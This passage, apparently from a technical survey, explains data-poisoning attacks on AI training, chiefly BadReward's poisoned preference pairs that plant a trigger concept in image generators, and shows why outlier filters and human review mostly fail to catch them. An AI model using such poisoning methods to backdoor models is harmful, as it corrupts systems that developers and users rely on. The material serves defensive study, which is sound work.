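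Both steps depend on features of these particular attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses with a reference output is hard for open-ended tasks. A reference model's poem, for example, shares few word pairs with any other poem, so nearly every clean response looks suspicious. The second step works only if the planted text makes up a large part of the response. In the example with vectors of length 1, if the planted sentence accounts for 5% of the squared length instead of half, each poison is $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$ from the center, barely closer than the clean responses.

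The poisons in PoisonForge avoid both conditions. Their tasks are poems and stories, and in one version of the attack the responses mention different members of a category, such as countries in Central America. The exercises in Furukawa and Oprea's attack share no sentence either, because every response is a different question. Repetition may be easier to see once a model has learned it, and *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for repeated content in the trained model's answers instead of in the data.

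### Preference pairs for image generators

Developers of image generators also train on human preferences. A person sees two images made for the same prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model $r$ learns to predict these choices by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the chosen image, $x_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then tunes the generator to produce images with a high reward. Some methods skip the reward model and tune the generator on the pairs directly.

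*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) describes BadReward, a version of feature collision that targets this stage. The attacker slightly alters an image so that its embedding resembles that of an image with an extra concept, then pairs it with a clearly worse image. The annotator picks the altered image because it is better, and the reward model learns to favor the hidden concept. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the tuned generators added the concept (such as eyeglasses) to as many as 97% of images for prompts with the trigger (such as old people).

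Human review is little help in detecting poisoned pairs. In a study of 120 such pairs, annotators preferred the altered image in 92% and flagged fewer than 1% as odd.

Deep k-NN used class labels to detect feature-collision poisons, but a preference pair has no class label. It records only which image was preferred, and in these poisons that preference is correct. Duan and colleagues therefore tried scores that use no labels, applying them to the embedding of the chosen image and to the difference between the two images' embeddings. They also used a reward model trained on clean pairs, reasoning that it should give a low reward to an image whose embedding contains a concept absent from the prompt.

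| Outlier score | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest, chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small reward gap between the images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

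A filter with a respectable AUROC of 0.808 still misses almost 94% of the poisons at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but the defender can use only the strictest ones.

The measured values are close to those of a simple model in which the scores of clean pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of poisons one with mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.85. The model gives an AUROC of 0.79, and the filter catches 6.7% of poisons at a 1% false positive rate and 24% at 5%. A typical poison in this model scores higher than 85% of clean pairs. The AUROC is well above 0.5 because it measures how often a random poison scores higher than a random clean pair. But a filter with a 1% false positive rate flags only pairs that score higher than 99% of clean ones, and few poisons score that high.

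If 200 of 10,000 preference pairs are poisoned, the filter at a 1% false positive rate deletes 98 clean pairs and 13 poisoned ones, which lowers the poisoned share of the data from 2.0% to 1.9%. Under the model, catching half of the poisoned pairs would mean deleting 15% of the clean ones, and catching 90% would mean deleting about half of the clean ones. Neither option is attractive, because human preferences are expensive to collect.

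The AUROC of 0.808 may be inflated. Duan and colleagues point out that one generator, Flux.1, made the poisoned images, while the clean ones came from 18 generators. The score may partly reflect the style of Flux.1 instead of the poison.

The result for the difference of the embeddings supports this suspicion. Subtracting the rejected image's embedding adds that image's variation. If the two images vary independently, the variance doubles, and the poisons' average score lies about 0.53 standard deviations above the clean average instead of 1.05. The simple model then predicts an AUROC of about 0.66, well above the measured 0.529, so something other than added noise must have removed the signal. If Flux.1 made both images in each poisoned pair, subtraction would cancel their shared style, which would explain the drop. A test with clean images from the same generator would show whether the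 suspicion is correct.

Isolation Forest scored the poisons as more normal than the clean pairs. It splits on one coordinate at a time, so it can miss small changes across many coordinates, which the Mahalanobis distance would add up. Images from a single generator may also vary less than the clean set, which would put them where the clean data is densest.

The attacker alters these images so that their embeddings move toward those of genuine images of another concept, whereas the backdoored web images that density scores found were in sparse regions of CLIP embeddings. An altered image's embedding can therefore be wrong for its prompt and still have ordinary neighbors. Of the scores tested, only the clean reward model's took the prompt into account, and it caught at most 3% of the poisons at a false positive rate of 1%.
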